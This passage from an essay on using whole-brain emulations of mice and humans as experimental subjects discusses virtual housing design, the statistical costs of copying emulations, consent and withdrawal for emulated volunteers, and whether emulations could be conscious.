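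A program could log every object each emulated mouse touched and every encounter it had, so enrichment would not have to add unknown noise. The experimenter could replay any of these events exactly, give every mouse the same shelter, or vary the shelters according to a list.

Disagreements between laboratories would also be easier to trace than they were for Mallien and colleagues. Two virtual laboratories could compare their files. If 32 settings differed, they could swap half of them and check whether the difference in results moved with them, then keep halving the remaining candidates. Five rounds would identify the setting responsible if there was only one. If several settings acted together, the search would take longer, but the list of candidates would still be known.

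Richer rooms would still have drawbacks. Adding objects, smells and companions takes more computation, and so does adding rooms. Richer rooms also make causes harder to identify. Suppose the drug makes a mouse turn left instead of right, and on the left it finds a shelter, sleeps well and is calmer the next day. The drug did cause the calm in that run, but only because of where the shelter stood. A bare room would have had no shelter to find. An experimenter would need several runs with slightly different starting points to learn whether the drug usually calms mice.

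Replaying sensory input could separate the drug's direct effect from such accidents. The program could record everything the untreated copy saw, heard and felt, and feed the same signals to the treated copy. The treated mouse's surroundings would then not respond to its movements, which is very unusual for a brain and could cause abnormalities of its own. The method might suit an experiment lasting a few seconds but not one lasting weeks.

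### More subjects and more running time

If emulated mice can suffer, correcting the standardization fallacy may increase the suffering, because a varied design needs more animals to scan and more runs. The table applies the drug example to a 105-day experiment, the length of the study by Körholz and colleagues, with a treated and an untreated run in each case.

| Design | Runs | Simulated life | Standard deviation of the estimate |
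|---|---|---|---|
| One mouse in one room | 2 | 7 months | 1.00 |
| A thousand copies of one mouse in one room | 2,000 | 575 years | 1.00 |
| Ten mice, each in a different room | 20 | 6 years | 0.32 |
| Ten mice, each in all ten rooms | 200 | 58 years | 0.32 |

Mass copying is the worst choice on both counts, because the thousand copies are one mouse statistically but may be a thousand mice ethically. Whether identical copies count separately is unsettled. *Can software suffer?*, Cision's press release for Sandberg's 2014 paper, lists the status of parallel copies as an open question. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) develops a view that ties consciousness to the causal organization a physical system actually has, regardless of how an observer describes it. On that view, a copy running on a second machine would seem to be a second subject,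 even if it never did anything different from the first.

Putting each mouse in a different room gives nearly as small an error as testing every mouse in every room. If particular mice reacted unusually to particular rooms, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors would be 0.35 and 0.32. The larger design is worth its extra 52 years of simulated life only if the experimenter wants to know which rooms change the drug's effect, or whether the animals or the rooms matter more.

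Scanning kills the animal, so the number of living mice used matters too. Three scanned mice and twenty rooms would give an error of about 0.39 and the wrong direction about once in 200 experiments. In this example rooms vary more than animals, and a programmer can add a room without killing an animal. If animals varied more than rooms, adding rooms would spare fewer animals, and the laboratory would have to choose between killing more of them and accepting a less general result.

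Linssen and Koene say that emulations could also run faster than real time, given enough computing power. Fifty-eight years of simulated life might then pass in a week. Nobody could watch that much mouse life as it happened, the way an inspector can look into cages, so oversight would have to rely on automatic checks for signs of distress. Somebody would first have to validate those checks.

### Human emulations and consent

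Emulated people would raise the same scientific problems. A thousand copies of one volunteer would still sample only one person, and an empty virtual room would be a strange place to study human thought. Kugele and colleagues point out that a judge's decisions depend on laws, precedents, jurors and lawyers as well as a brain. Studying an emulated judge alone in a grey room could not show how judges decide cases. For a person, such a room would also resemble solitary confinement.

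Consent complicates the remedy. The person who agrees to a brain scan may not be the person who will live in the experiment. Chomanski observes that an air passenger chooses to depend on the pilot, whereas an emulation cannot accept or refuse its dependence before it exists. He adds that the problem would be simpler if uploading preserved personal identity, because people could then arrange protection for their emulated lives in advance. Even then, consent to one experiment might not cover being in ten rooms at once.

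The saved states that make emulations good controls would also weaken the right to withdraw. If an emulated volunteer refused to continue, an experimenter could reload the state from before the refusal, reword the request and try again until the volunteer said yes. The emulation would remember only the last attempt. Allowing this would make consent worthless, so a review board would have to treat a refusal in any run as binding on all copies.

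Linssen and Koene also warn that whoever runs a human emulation could read the activity of its whole brain, which may reveal memories and thoughts that the person never agreed to share. They think the law should specify who is liable if a defective or low-fidelity model harms the person it emulates. In a housing experiment, the researcher might be trying to measure that harm.

### Studies of mechanism

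A neuroscientist might reply that much research does not aim to predict what happens in other settings. Someone studying how a circuit works needs internal validity, and a saved emulation provides an ideal comparison because the experimenter can delete a single connection, rerun the same minute and see what changes.

One emulated mouse in one virtual room is enough to support a modest claim, and running a thousand copies would be a waste. If deleting a connection stops the mouse from grooming, then that connection is necessary for grooming in that model under those conditions.

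Most claims about mechanism are meant to apply beyond one environment. In the experiments by Rampon and colleagues, for example, the degree to which losing NMDA receptors impaired memory seemed to depend on the cage. Results from an emulated mouse tested in only one virtual room could mislead in the same way, and more precise measurements in that room would not reveal the problem.

Researchers must also justify the step from the model to the animal. Kugele and colleagues describe a digital copy of a pocket watch that shows the right time but has no spring, so it cannot help anyone predict what a tighter spring would do. An emulation is much better because it is supposed to copy the parts that matter, but only an experiment on living brains can test whether it does so for the circuit in question. A study done entirely on a computer establishes a mechanism only for the emulation.

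Given this objection, one room is enough to show that a circuit can produce a behaviour, but a researcher who claims that brains do produce it this way should test other rooms too. In a virtual laboratory, needing more animals and cages is no longer a reason not to.

### If emulations feel nothing

Perhaps no emulation will ever have experiences, as critics of functionalism suspect. If they are right, a bare virtual room would harm nobody, and only the scientific problem would remain.

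That half includes the abnormal-animal argument as well as the standardization fallacy, because both concern the quality of the data. An emulated mouse that runs in circles because its room is empty is a poor model of a healthy mouse, whether or not it minds. The welfare of emulated mice would no longer matter, so the worry about running time would go away. The laboratory could use as many rooms as it could afford, so it would have even less reason to use only one. The mice that it scanned and recorded would still have been alive, and the case for housing them well would not change.

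Whether emulations would feel anything is disputed. Kanai and Ma argue that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious, and that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulated brain has to say which relevant structure it lacks. Some theories do, such as integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware. Kanai and Ma cite work by Findlay and colleagues arguing that, on this theory, an ordinary computer could reproduce everything a system does without having its experience. Kanai and Ma do not claim that present machines are conscious. The forum post *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* goes further, arguing that whole-brain emulations would clearly deserve moral concern because the features that matter are computational.

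A few people think that welfare does not require experience. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) includes the argument that software could be the "subject of a life", as animals are in Tom Regan's philosophy, even if the software had no mind. Other respondents thought consciousness was almost certainly necessary for welfare. Their view is easier to defend, because it is hard to say what an emulated mouse would lose in a bare room if it experienced nothing.

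On Kanai and Ma's account, the organization that matters for consciousness may include the boundary between a brain, its body and its world. A brain model with no body, like Shiu's, might then lack something that an emulated mouse with a full body in a furnished virtual room would have. If so, improvements that make an emulation a better research subject could also make it more likely to be conscious, and a laboratory could not assume that its emulations still felt nothing after giving them realistic bodies and environments.
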